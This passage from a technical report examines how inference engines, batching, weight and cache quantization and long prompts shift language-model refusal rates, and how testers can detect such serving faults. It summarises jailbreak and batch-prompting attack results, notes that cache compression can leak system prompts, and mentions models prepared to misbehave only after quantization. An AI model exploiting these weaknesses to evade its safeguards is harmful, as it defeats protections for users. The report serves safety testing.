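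This changed about one in five labels in the two affected families of classifiers, including labels the models had assigned with high confidence. The effect disappeared when Kasa and colleagues numbered only the real tokens. If a chat model's engine made a similar mistake, the lead of "Sorry" over "Sure" would protect against it much less than it protects against rounding.

### Engines and chips

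Changing the inference engine can affect results more than batching does. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same models in five engines and compared them, using Hugging Face's transformers library as the reference. They kept the weights, hardware, temperature (0) and batch size (1) the same. On JailbreakBench, a collection of 100 harmful questions, the vulnerability of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B varied by 8.9 percentage points across engines.

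That is about nine questions, and the same model's score on school mathematics problems varied by 16.6 points, so the engine may have changed the model's answers generally, with no special effect on safety. Pape and colleagues attribute the differences between engines partly to numerical drift from optimizations such as CUDA graphs, and partly to default settings. For example, an engine might lower the logits of words that have already appeared unless the user turns this off. The arithmetic is correct in that case, but two testers who think they are running the same model will measure different refusal rates.

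Pape and colleagues also surveyed 35,000 machine learning papers and found that researchers rarely report which engine they used. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) attributes roughly 39% of the variation in benchmark scores under default settings to the engine. Published refusal rates are therefore hard to compare when the engine's name and version are missing.

There is less evidence on chips. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compares token probabilities on three types of Nvidia GPU and Huawei's Ascend 910 at batch sizes from 2 to 16, but it does not measure refusals. Pape and colleagues repeated some of their tests on the L40 and found differences of up to 17.2 points between engines, close to the result on the H100. No study so far seems to have made a controlled comparison of refusals on different chips.

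### Fewer bits for the weights

Quantization changes more answers than ordinary rounding does. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured both effects on the same 2,400 questions. They used two decision models (models that choose from a fixed list of answers), one with 9 billion weights and one with 27 billion.

| Change | Share of decisions that changed |
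|---|---|
| Server restart, engine, batch size or kernel | 0 to 0.92% |
| 8-bit weights | 0.88 to 2.12% |
| 4-bit weights | 3.50 to 5.79% |

The experiment illustrates how an average can hide changes, although its questions did not concern safety. On a larger set of 31,275 questions, a 4-bit version of the bigger model gave only six fewer correct answers overall, but 436 of its decisions had become worse and almost as many had improved.

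Research on quantization and safety predates most work on batching. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), Hong and colleagues reported in *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024) that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness. In 2025, Kharinaev and colleagues tested 66 quantized versions and found, according to Kaya, that no method was consistently the safest.

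In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compared quantized versions of six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In nine cases, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, while the quality of ordinary answers improved or fell by no more than 2 points. The largest drop in refusals was in a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B made with a method called GPTQ, even though its ordinary answers scored 8 points higher on similarity to reference answers.

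The table shows how much the format matters. The number after Q is the approximate number of bits, and AWQ and GPTQ are 4-bit methods that use sample text to choose the rounded values. The last column uses a separate score from a judge model, so its maximum is below 68.

| Format | Versions tested | Large refusal loss at stable quality | Largest change in refusal rate, judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
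| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 points |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 points |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 points |

Q4_K_M, AWQ and GPTQ use similar numbers of bits but gave very different results, so a tester can't infer a model's refusal rate from its bit width. All the large losses remained after a second judge model relabelled 11,470 answers, but no human checked the labels.

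Kaya's experiments may explain why such studies disagree. They covered three models with 3 to 4 billion weights, mostly in a standard 4-bit format that rounds each weight to the nearest available value. The 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had become more cautious rather than better at recognizing harm.

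Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite direction in a different test, in which Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant answer and let the model continue. The 4-bit version produced harmful text in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0%. After labelling 800 of the answers by hand, Kaya estimated a larger increase of 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error (6 to 33 points). The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

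To find the cause, Kaya mirrored the rounding errors, halved them, and replaced them with random ones. If quantization changes a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, the mirrored version has 0.47 and the half-size version 0.515. Mirroring the errors appeared to reverse both effects, although neither reversal was statistically significant on its own. Random errors of the same size had almost no effect on average. The half-size errors barely changed how well Llama predicted ordinary text, but they already lowered its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts by 5.8 percentage points.

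Whether refusals rise or fall depends on the particular rounding errors, so two 4-bit versions of the same model can behave differently. Kadadekar found that an AWQ version of Llama 3.2 3B refused 22.7 percentage points less often, while Kaya tested another AWQ version of that model on other prompts and found no significant change. The conversion software, the prompts or both could explain the difference.

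In Kaya's study, versions with 8-bit weights were much closer to the originals, with no significant change in the overall rate. But the label still changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, in both directions, in the test with a compliant opening. A tester who measures a model in bf16 can expect a similar overall rate from 8-bit versions like these, but they may not refuse the same prompts.

Researchers have also shown that someone can deliberately prepare a model to behave well at full precision and misbehave after quantization.

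### A smaller cache

Operators can also compress the key-value cache by storing its entries in fewer bits or by deleting some of them. Neither method changes the weights, so a tester who downloads the same weights may not know that the production server compresses its cache.

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, stored the KV caches of eleven models in fewer bits and counted how many refusals turned into compliance. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, although its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%. Gemma 2 9B kept nearly all its refusals with a 3-bit cache but lost 91.8% with a 2-bit one.

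Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to quantization using one scale for many numbers. If the largest entry in a group is 70, a 4-bit format may have to round everything in the group to multiples of 10, so an entry of 3 becomes 0. In some models, the entries that matter for refusal are among the small ones. Perplexity averages over everything the model represents, so it may hardly change when those entries are rounded to 0.

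They also tested vLLM with its 8-bit floating-point cache, which operators use in production. A Qwen model lost 30.3% of its refusals with one such format, *e5m2*, and 7.1% with another, *e4m3*. Between 16 and 32, e5m2 can represent only every fourth whole number and e4m3 every second one. Two operators who advertise an "8-bit cache" could therefore have quite different refusal rates. The figures do not include prompts that changed from compliance to refusal, so the net loss could be smaller.

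*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) finds that common methods of deleting cache entries can make a model ignore some of its instructions and reveal its system prompt to users. According to *AnchorKV* (2026), deletion may also remove the harmful part of a jailbreak prompt from the cache. These methods usually keep the tokens that receive the most attention, so if the text disguising a harmful request receives more attention than the request itself, the model may no longer have enough information to recognize the request as harmful.

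The scoring method can make the effect of cache deletion on refusals look larger than it is. In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-3B, each after 2,048 tokens of harmless text. When they deleted about 70% of the cache, the refusal rate fell from 98.0% to 80.5%, as measured by a program that searched for typical refusal phrases. As measured by a classifier trained to recognize harmful answers, the rate was 99.0% before the deletion and 99.5% after. A person who read the 56 answers on which the two methods disagreed sided with the classifier on 53. Most were refusals without the usual phrases.

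The real effect was not always zero. On another set of 200 prompts, the classifier found a drop from 97.0% to 92.5%.

### Long inputs

Some models are more likely to give harmful answers when the prompt is long, even on a server that works correctly. *Safety in Batches?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on Llama 3.1 8B that surrounds a harmful question with related text, for a total of about 6,650 tokens. The attack succeeded on 40% of the JailbreakBench questions, compared with 2% when the questions were asked alone. This is a weakness of the model, and further training might reduce it. A bug that drops the first 4,000 tokens of a conversation could also raise the rate, but engineers would have to fix it in the serving engine.

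Comparing short and long prompts cannot show whether a weakness comes from the model or from the serving software and its settings, because both the text and the serving configuration change. The tester has to run the same long prompt in the production engine and in a reference implementation, a simpler and slower version that is assumed to be correct. If the model complies in both, the weakness is probably in the model. If it complies more often in the production engine over many such prompts, the serving software or its settings are probably responsible.

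Chen and colleagues used this kind of comparison for the compressed cache, running every prompt with the full cache and again with the reduced one. They also varied the length of the harmless text. Without any harmless text, deleting cache entries did not change the rate of refusal phrases. With 512 tokens of it, the rate fell by 3 points, which could be chance, and with 2,048 tokens it fell by 17.5 points. A test with only short prompts would have missed this change. The change was mostly in wording, but a real loss of refusals could depend on length in the same way.

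### Batch prompting is something else

Kim and colleagues mainly study *batch prompting*, in which a user puts several questions into one prompt. Models often answered a harmful question they had refused on its own when it was placed among several harmless ones, such as simple sums. Across six models, the average attack success rate on JailbreakBench rose from 0.8% to 62.2%. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.3-Chat and 66% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

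In batch prompting, all the questions are part of the same text, so the harmless ones can influence how the model treats the harmful one. This effect would occur even if the server handled one request at a time. The requests in a server batch are separate texts, and the attention step never mixes their tokens. When Kim and colleagues write that attacks become more effective with "batch size", they mean the number of questions in the prompt, not the number of requests the server processes together, which is what the term means in this report. Their remedy is to train the model on such prompts, and batch-invariant kernels would not help.

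### Safety classifiers on the same servers

The safety classifiers that many services put around a model also run under a serving configuration, so rounding and bugs can affect them too. None of the studies described here tests for such effects in a deployed safety classifier. The nearest evidence is from Kasa and colleagues, whose classifiers sorted news articles, film reviews and short texts by topic, opinion or emotion.

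The results suggest that testers should record the classifier's scores as well as its decisions. In bf16, changing only the batch shape moved up to 56.7 percentage points of probability from some labels to others. The size of this shift shows that scores can change considerably even when the label stays the same. Score changes matter when a service blocks content above a fixed score. If the limit is 0.9 and the score for "harmful" falls from 0.93 to 0.88, the service lets the text through, even though "harmful" is still the most likely label.

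Safety tests often use such classifiers to grade answers, and the graders have their own serving configurations. Kaya's main judge, for example, was a 4-bit model that missed many harmful answers Kaya had identified by hand. A tester who changes the server for the model and the grader at the same time cannot tell which change affected the refusal rate.

In a deployed service, running the chat model and the classifier on the same engine can also be a safety problem. If a bug in the engine cuts off the end of long texts, both may miss a harmful request there.

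## Why standard benchmark runs miss these bugs

A benchmark or safety test can miss a configuration-dependent bug because none of its requests runs under the faulty configuration, or because so few do that the score hardly changes. Adding prompts can help only in the second case.

### Runs that never reach the fault

Evaluators usually choose convenient serving settings and keep them for the whole run. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical setup using lm-eval, a popular open-source program that sends benchmark questions to a model and scores the answers. The main runs used one version of vLLM and split each model across eight H100s. Even Kadadekar's batching experiments covered only a small part of the range found in user traffic.

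| Setting | Documented test runs | User traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 1 to 32 (Kadadekar) | Can change after every token |
| Sequence length | At most 2,048 tokens (Kadadekar) | Up to the context window, sometimes a million tokens |
| Chip | H100, with one repeat on the A100 (Kübler and colleagues) | For Claude, Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium |
| Engine | vLLM 0.10.0, with one repeat in transformers (Kübler and colleagues) | Whatever the operator runs, perhaps several versions at once |
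| Requests | A fixed list of questions | Uneven arrivals, long conversations, reused cache entries |

A single setting can determine whether a test finds a fault. *Batch Inference causes degraded performance*, by tanliboy, reports results for Gemma 2 9B on IFEval, a benchmark that checks whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit. With lm-eval's automatic batch size, which was 1 in this case, the model followed every instruction in 66% of the prompts. With a batch size of 32, it did so in only 5%. Anyone who relied on the automatic setting would have seen a normal score. This is one user's report, and tanliboy only suspected a cause (the sliding window), but the standard error was about 2 points, so chance cannot explain the gap.

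The trigger for a bug can be very narrow. *Bug Report*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a model that gave degraded answers when the program put 7 padding tokens in front of a prompt containing an image. Text-only prompts worked at every padding length the reporter tried. The 7 tokens also brought the total length to 289, so either the amount of padding or the total length could have been the trigger. A tester who sends prompts one at a time normally adds no padding, so they would not see this fault.

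Evaluators can also score a multiple-choice benchmark by reading the probability the model assigns to each option instead of letting it write an answer. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this where possible because it removes the noise from random sampling. But a run scored this way skips the sampling step, so it cannot detect bugs there, such as the ChatGPT bug of February 2024 and Claude's top-k bug.

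Even people who know about a bug may be unable to trigger it. Gu and colleagues considered 36 known silent errors in model code and kernels for their tests. Seven required particular hardware (Nvidia's Blackwell chips or AMD's GPUs), and nine involved models too large for the researchers' machines. Four more needed an old version of the engine or a very specific combination of simultaneous requests or input length.

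### How far a rare fault moves the score

Let f be the share of test requests that reach the fault, and d the added chance of a bad answer there. The expected failure rate then rises by f × d. If failures are independent, the chance that a run of n prompts contains no added failure is

(1 − f × d)^n

When Anthropic's routing error began, it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests (f). Anthropic published no value for d, the share of affected requests that fail because of the error, so this example assumes 10%. That would be the value if, for instance, the error disturbed half of the affected answers and the model still reached the right result in four out of five of those. A tester running 1,000 prompts would then expect 0.8 added failures on average and have a 45% chance of seeing none.

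An added failure is also hard to recognize. If the model fails on 2% of prompts without the bug, the tester should expect 20 failures in 1,000, with a standard deviation of 4.4. The bug raises the expected number to 20.8, so a result of 17 or 24 would be unremarkable with or without it. In the worst hour of the routing error, when f was 16%, the expected number would have been 36. That many failures would probably have raised suspicion, but only if someone had run the test in that hour.

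To find out how many prompts would reveal the difference reliably, a tester can use a standard sample-size formula, which Miller adapts to language models. In simplified form it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

where δ is the difference to detect and V is the variance of the score difference for a single prompt. The two constants correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The table applies it to the example, with a separate set of n prompts for the healthy server and for the suspect one.

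| | Mixed traffic (f = 0.8%) | Only the faulty configuration (f = 100%) | Only other configurations (f = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected added failures in 1,000 prompts | 0.8 | 100 | 0 |
| Prompts for a 95% chance of at least one added failure | About 3,740 | 29 | No number is enough |
| Prompts per server to detect the higher failure rate | About 490,000 | About 100 | No number is enough |

Tests of the service as a whole will almost always miss the bug, even though it is easy to find by testing the right configuration. This fits Anthropic's admission that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

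Ordinary benchmarks have far fewer than 490,000 questions. Under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions, and HumanEval, a well-known programming benchmark, has 164. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, cites a 2020 finding by Card and colleagues that standard test sets in language research are too small to detect many of the effects that papers report.

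### A run without any failures

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 1,000 prompts without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%.

That bound applies to the mixture of configurations from which the test drew its requests, and says little about any one of them. In the example with f = 0.8%, only about 8 of the 1,000 prompts reach the fault. Eight good answers are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31% in the faulty configuration. (The rule of three is too rough for such small numbers and would give 38%.)

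The bound also doesn't cover configurations that the test left out. Suppose a tester covers the configurations that handle 90% of a service's traffic and finds no failures in 1,000 prompts. The tested part can contribute at most about 0.27 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The untested 10% could contribute up to 10 points, so the overall rate could be as high as about 10.3%. It is probably much lower, but that judgment has to rest on knowledge of the software, because the test provides no evidence about the untested configurations.

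### Comparing the same prompts

A tester can remove much of the noise by running the same prompts under two configurations and comparing the results prompt by prompt. The model tends to fail hard prompts in both runs, so differences in prompt difficulty largely cancel out.

Suppose a model gives 20 bad answers to 1,000 prompts on one server and 30 on another. If these were two separate samples, chance alone would produce an increase of at least 10 about 8% of the time. Now suppose a prompt-by-prompt comparison shows that 12 results became worse and 2 became better. The other 986 results are the same on both servers, so they are no evidence about which server is better. If the servers were equally good, each of the 14 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability that at least 12 would be for the worse is only about 0.6%.

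This is a version of a test that the statistician McNemar published in 1947. If b results became worse and c became better, his original version calculates

(b − c)² / (b + c)

In the example, the test statistic is 100/14, or about 7.1. When the servers are equally good, values above 3.84 occur about 5% of the time. Kübler and colleagues recommend the coin-toss version, which gives exact probabilities and can be set to test only for deterioration. With 25,282 questions, they found that an 8-bit key-value cache lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B by 0.79 points. A drop that clear would occur by chance about twice in 100,000 tries. They calculate that treating the two scores as independent would typically overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2.

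They also measured how often scores change when there is no bug. Repeating the same run flipped 1.3% of the scores from right to wrong or the reverse. Using one GPU instead of eight flipped 2.4%, switching to A100s 2.7%, and switching to the transformers library 2.8%. The flips went both ways in similar numbers, and none of these changes lowered accuracy significantly. A tester therefore cannot treat every flip as a sign of a bug.

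These harmless flips limit how much pairing reduces the number of prompts needed. In a paired comparison, V is roughly the share of scores that flip. With 1.3% harmless flips, the earlier example still needs about 160,000 prompts on mixed traffic, each sent to both servers. That is a third of the number needed without pairing, but far more than most safety tests contain.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving effort by dropping questions whose score rarely changes. They ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times with mild random sampling on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and removed the 5,604 questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. This cut the test almost in half but kept 86% to 89% of the flips that two kinds of compression caused. The method suits disturbances that resemble small random errors. But a bug that drops the end of a long prompt can also spoil easy questions, so the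 method might remove the prompts that would reveal it.

### Failures that come in clusters

The formula (1 − f × d)^n assumes that each prompt has an independent chance of reaching the fault. Anthropic's sticky routing broke this assumption because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 prompts as 50 conversations of 20 prompts each, and the router picks a server only once per conversation. The expected number of added failures is still 0.8, but the test has only 50 independent chances of reaching a faulty server, however many prompts each conversation contains. The chance that no prompt reaches a faulty server therefore rises from 0.03% to 67%, and the chance of no added failure rises from 45% to 70%. If one conversation does reach a faulty server, all 20 of its prompts go there, and the tester may dismiss the result as one odd conversation.

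Test questions can form clusters too. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several answers wrong. In Miller's calculation with Anthropic's models, the standard error was 1.34 points when he accounted for this. The usual formula, which does not, gave 0.44 and would have made the score look three times as precise as it was.

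Repeated answers to the same prompt are also correlated, so ten answers to each of 100 prompts contain less information than one answer to each of 1,000. Repetition still helps when sampling is random, provided the tester averages the answers to each prompt before calculating the standard error. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

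*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is half what it should be, a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about two thirds of the time. An evaluator may then report a difference that does not exist, or claim to have ruled out a decline that is still consistent with the data.

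### Graders, recovery and averages

f and d describe what happens on the server, but a score also depends on what the grader checks. Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes lowers d on any benchmark that grades only the final answer. Recovery is less useful when Claude Code or a similar agent runs commands, because a wrong command can take effect before the model can correct it.

Automatic graders make errors in both directions. Some mistake a change of wording for a change in behaviour, which accounted for 73% of the apparent flips that Kadadekar had reviewed. These false alarms raise the baseline and make a real increase harder to detect. Others miss bad answers. If a grader misses half of them, d is effectively halved, and 1,000 prompts without a recorded failure show only that the true rate is below about 0.6%, rather than 0.3%. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a method by Feng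 and colleagues (2026) that corrects for an imperfect AI judge when a tester wants to certify that the failure rate is below a given limit.

A grader may also never see the evidence of a bug. In the case of the 7 padding tokens, the faulty output included a special token that the software removes when it converts tokens to text. The remaining text was a plain image caption, although the user had asked for something else. The person who reported the bug said the output "looks like sampling variance".

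An average also gives every failure the same weight, so a wrong quiz answer counts as much as working instructions for a weapon. If a bug caused 25 disastrous answers among the 25,282 questions that Kübler and colleagues used, the score would fall by 0.1 points, which is about the standard error they found between healthy configurations. Kadadekar therefore recommends reporting rare flips separately, with their direction, even when the overall result shows no effect.

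An average over several benchmarks can also hide a fault that affects only one of them, perhaps because that benchmark has the longest prompts. Kübler and colleagues therefore use a second test, which examines the benchmark with the clearest drop and corrects for having picked the worst of several. For a version of Llama 3.1 8B with 8-bit weights, the overall decline was 0.11 points, and chance would produce a decline at least that large about 21% of the time. In the second test, the corresponding figure was 1.4%. They ran several tests on many versions, so this one result is weak evidence of a real decline, but it is a good reason to run the affected benchmark again.

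### Faults that ordinary runs catch

Large, varied test runs do find faults that affect many requests. In 43.8% of the silent errors that Gu and colleagues studied, the symptom was a lower score on a standard benchmark. The share among all such bugs, including unreported ones, is unknown.

When Kübler and colleagues tested a 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B in vLLM, its score fell from 57.2% to 17.7%. A spot check in transformers showed a much smaller loss, so they suspected a bug in vLLM. This drop was large enough to reveal a problem without a statistical test, as was the nearly 30% fall on HellaSwag caused by the Gemma 3 bug in vLLM.

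A benchmark run can miss even a broad fault if the test settings don't trigger it or the tester has no trustworthy score for comparison. The Gemma 3 bug, for example, should affect only prompts longer than the sliding window. HellaSwag questions are short, so whether a run reveals the bug may depend on how many worked examples the tester puts before each question. Without a reference score, a tester may mistake a poor result for the model's true ability.

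A low score also gives little indication of the cause. The developers spent months on wrong explanations of the Gemma 3 fault, even though the drop was large and repeatable. A user named dzhulgakov, who tested the earlier Gemma 2, reports in *Can't repro MMLU* that the base model scored only 58% on MMLU in transformers. He got further than the Gemma 3 developers by comparing the model's intermediate results with those of his company's own implementation. They diverged after every second layer, where Gemma 2 uses a sliding window. MMLU prompts are shorter than that window, so switching it off should have made no difference, but it raised the score to 71%. He had not found the exact error, but he knew which part of the code contained it, and the fault was gone in version 4.42.3 of the library.

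## Tests that compare configurations directly

The user who traced the Gemma 2 fault to its sliding-window layers could read the model's intermediate results as well as its score. Few testers have that much access. An operator's engineers can compare the output of every layer under two configurations, but a customer of a closed service can compare only text. Testers with less access need more samples and learn less about what caused a difference.

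### With access to internal values

The most detailed test runs one prompt through both the serving engine and a reference implementation, then compares the output of each component. Matching the outputs takes extra work because the two programs organize the computation differently. For example, the transformers library computes queries, keys and values in three separate steps, while vLLM computes them in one, so an engineer has to join the three arrays from transformers before comparing them with vLLM's.

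Ekka, the system that Gu and colleagues built for this purpose, leaves the matching to a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main tests). The language model reads the code of both programs, pairs up the equivalent components and writes a short program that brings their outputs into the same shape. Ekka then has to decide whether a remaining difference is a bug or just rounding. It runs the reference twice, once in the usual low precision and once in full precision, and calculates an error ratio for each component:

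R = ‖target − full-precision reference‖ / ‖low-precision reference − full-precision reference‖

The double bars stand for the distance between two arrays, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Suppose the low-precision reference is 0.02 from the full-precision result, and the engine under test is 0.09 from it. The ratio is 0.09 / 0.02 = 4.5. Rounding in the reference accounts for a distance of only 0.02, so the engine probably has a fault in or before this component. Ekka treats ratios above 1.5 as suspicious.

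Gu and colleagues checked this threshold on three models that ran correctly. The 99th percentile of the ratios for correct components ranged from 0.93 to 1.41, depending on the model and engine. In nine reproduced bugs, the faulty components had ratios from 3.13 to 1,093.75. The ratio does not measure how bad the text looks. The wrong window size that made Gemma 3 produce garbage in SGLang had the lowest ratio, 3.13, while the vLLM bug that left the same model fluent had a ratio of 17.

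An error in one component also raises the ratios of later ones, so Ekka looks for the earliest component after which the ratios stay high. It treats a single spike as a likely mistake in matching the arrays. In a test on 17 known bugs, each run listed three possible faulty components, and the actual one was among them in 80% of first attempts. Two general-purpose coding agents with the same language model succeeded less often. A diagnosis cost about $30. Ekka also found the causes of four bugs that were still open, and the developers confirmed all four.

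Each of these runs started from a bug that someone had already noticed and could reproduce. Gu and colleagues consider Ekka less suitable for concurrency bugs and hardware corruption, which may leave no stable difference to trace.

The ratio can also hide an error that affects only one token, because each distance covers a whole array. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens, each with a rounding error of 1 unit, so the distance is √10,000 = 100. If a bug gives one token an error of 100 units, the distance rises to about 141 and the ratio to 1.41, which is still below the threshold. Calculating the ratio separately for each token would reveal the error.

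Outsiders normally can't see a model's internal values, but a host could send them in compressed form. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) proposes a small fingerprint of these values, which a tester compares with the values from a trusted copy of the model. Two output tokens were enough to distinguish 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly. The method requires the host's cooperation. It also does not cover sampling, since a host could calculate a valid fingerprint for any text, including text the model would never have chosen. It would therefore not have revealed the top-k bug in Claude.

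### With control of the server

A tester who controls the server can look for bugs without a reference or a known right answer by changing something that should not affect the result and checking that the result stays the same. Software engineers call this *metamorphic testing*.

| First run | Second run | Bugs that could cause a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | Same prompt in a full batch, in different positions | Faulty kernel for large batches, data mixed up between requests |
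| No padding | Padding before or after the prompt | Missing mask, wrong position numbers |
| Whole prompt in one pass | Prompt in several pieces | Wrong causal mask |
| Empty cache | Earlier turns already in the cache | Outdated or mixed-up cache entries |
| Recorded graphs off | Recorded graphs on | Values frozen during recording |

The tester should fix an answer in advance, feed the same tokens to the server in both runs, and compare the logits at each position. Comparing the texts of two generated answers would be misleading, because a harmless change in one token can change everything after it. The tester should run the comparison once in a single pass and once token by token, because a single pass uses only the prefill code and would miss a bug in the decode kernels.

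If the kernels are batch-invariant, the logits in the first comparison should match bit for bit, and any difference is a failure. With ordinary kernels, the tester has to allow for rounding differences. None of these comparisons reveals a fault present in both runs, such as Gemma 3's misapplied sliding window in vLLM.

For a kernel that works in blocks of 128 tokens, a tester would choose input lengths of 127, 128 and 129, then 255, 256 and 257, and so on. Testing around every multiple of 128 up to 4,096 takes 96 runs. A tester would treat other limits the same way, using 999, 1,000 and 1,001 tokens for a 1,000-token window, or batch sizes of 8 and 9 if the engine has a recording for 8.

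Random lengths are a poor substitute for testing known boundaries directly. A random length between 1 and 4,096 has a 1 in 128 chance of being a multiple of 128, so 100 random lengths would include no such multiple about 46% of the time. But random shapes can reveal boundaries the tester does not know about, such as the matrix size at which a library switches to another kernel, so a sensible test uses both known boundaries and random shapes.

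### Random tests for kernels and compilers

Developers of kernels and compilers can test one operation at a time, which takes much less computation than running a whole model. In a small test, they can try thousands of shapes and number formats and compare each result with a simple calculation on an ordinary processor. *Fuzzers*, programs that generate test inputs automatically, can produce these cases.

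Even a very large test suite can cover a recent addition poorly and let bugs through. Roune, who led the software for one generation of Google's TPUs, writes in *Testing and Benchmarking of AI Compilers* that XLA probably has the most comprehensive tests of any machine learning compiler. While Google was developing its second-generation TPU, the chips that tested XLA would together have ranked among the world's five most powerful supercomputers, ignoring the higher precision such rankings require. The faulty approximate top-k still reached Anthropic, and Roune infers that the operation was new and had not been tested enough.

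Roune also blames how companies organize testing. Managers often give it low status and have no simple measure of how well a feature has been tested. Counting bug reports can mislead them, because a badly tested feature that nobody uses gets no reports. When tests are slow, engineers skip them. Roune often found that the accelerators in a test system sat idle more than 99% of the time while ordinary processors prepared the inputs and checked the results, so a company could run many more tests on the chips it already had.

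At one company, Roune made tests much shorter to write and built a fuzzer that takes an existing test and makes it more complicated without changing the correct result. For example, a test of an addition might reverse an array twice before adding. One handwritten test became 20. According to Roune's manager, this work found more bugs in two weeks than the whole team had in the previous year.

Roune also recommends a *reference backend*, a plain version of every operation that runs on a CPU and supplies the expected results. The developer runs each operation on the accelerator too and compares the two results, so the test can catch faults that do not appear on CPUs, such as the top-k bug. The plain version is slow, so Roune suggests storing a short fingerprint of each accepted result and recalculating the reference only when the accelerator's result changes, plus once every night. Running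 the same tests twice a night should give identical bits, and any difference may be due to a bug that depends on timing.

Li and colleagues report that wrong results from compiled models make up 19.2% of PyTorch's high-priority issues, almost the same share as crashes (19.57%). They propose AlignGuard, a testing technique based on the characteristics of the bugs they studied.

AI agents can now search for such faults too. In *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, Lebar (2026) looks for *miscompiles*, cases in which a compiler turns correct code into a program that computes something else. Lebar jokes in the subtitle about spending $10,000 in an afternoon. Four days later, an update estimated that a newer model had cut the cost per serious bug to perhaps a fifth, with very large error bars. At these prices, an operator could afford to search the compilers its own service uses, but someone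 would still have to separate the serious bugs from the trivial ones.

### With token probabilities

Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. A tester can then send the same text to two servers and compare the probabilities for the next token. One simple measure is the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences:

D = ½ Σ |p(i) − q(i)|

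Suppose one server assigns first-token probabilities of 90% to "Sorry", 8% to "Sure" and 2% to all other tokens, while another assigns 70%, 28% and 2%. The distance between the two distributions is 0.2. At temperature 0 both servers refuse, so comparing their texts would not reveal this difference. At temperature 1, the second server starts with "Sure" three and a half times as often as the first.

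The test fails if the distance is larger than rounding normally produces. The tester can measure the normal distance by repeating the same requests on a healthy server under varying load. *Beyond Reproducibility* uses the standard deviation and the range of each token's probability across repeated runs. The range matters because a tolerance based only on typical variation would flag every unusual but harmless run.

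*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracks the probabilities a service returns over time and can detect a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning, at a fraction of the cost of comparing texts. Its test cases were changes to the weights, so they show how small a change the method can detect but not how many serving bugs it would find. The method works only with services that return probabilities, and it can't reveal a bug in sampling if those probabilities come from before the sampling step.

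### With text and a copy of the weights

For open models, a tester can calculate the probabilities on a trusted machine and needs only text from the host. Karvonen and colleagues use this in a method they call Token-DiFR. Most engines draw a token by adding a random number g(i) to each logit z(i), scaled by the temperature T, and choosing the token with the highest total:

total(i) = z(i) + T × g(i)

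The random numbers come from a starting value called a *seed*. If the host and the tester use the same seed and the same method, they add the same numbers, so they should choose the same token unless rounding or a fault has changed the logits.

The tester feeds the prompt and the host's answer through the trusted copy in one pass and checks whether each token matches the one the copy would choose. More than 98% normally do. Where they differ, the score is the gap between the copy's totals for the two tokens. If the copy would choose "Sorry" with a total of 20.3 and the host returned "Sure" with 20.2, the score is 0.1, which rounding can explain. If the host returned a Thai character with a total of 9, the score is 11.3. The test caps very large scores, averages over many tokens and raises an alarm when the average exceeds a limit determined from healthy servers.

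With 300 output tokens, this test distinguished 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly. For Llama 3.1 8B, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect an 8-bit key-value cache, a wrong seed, or a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. If the host doesn't reveal its seed, the tester can set the temperature to 0, but this leaves most of the sampling code untested.

A fault in 0.8% of answers would barely move the average. Karvonen and colleagues also tried scores that give more weight to rare, large deviations, and found modest gains for rare bugs. A tester can also look at the highest individual scores, since a single score of 11.3 is worth investigating even if the average is normal.

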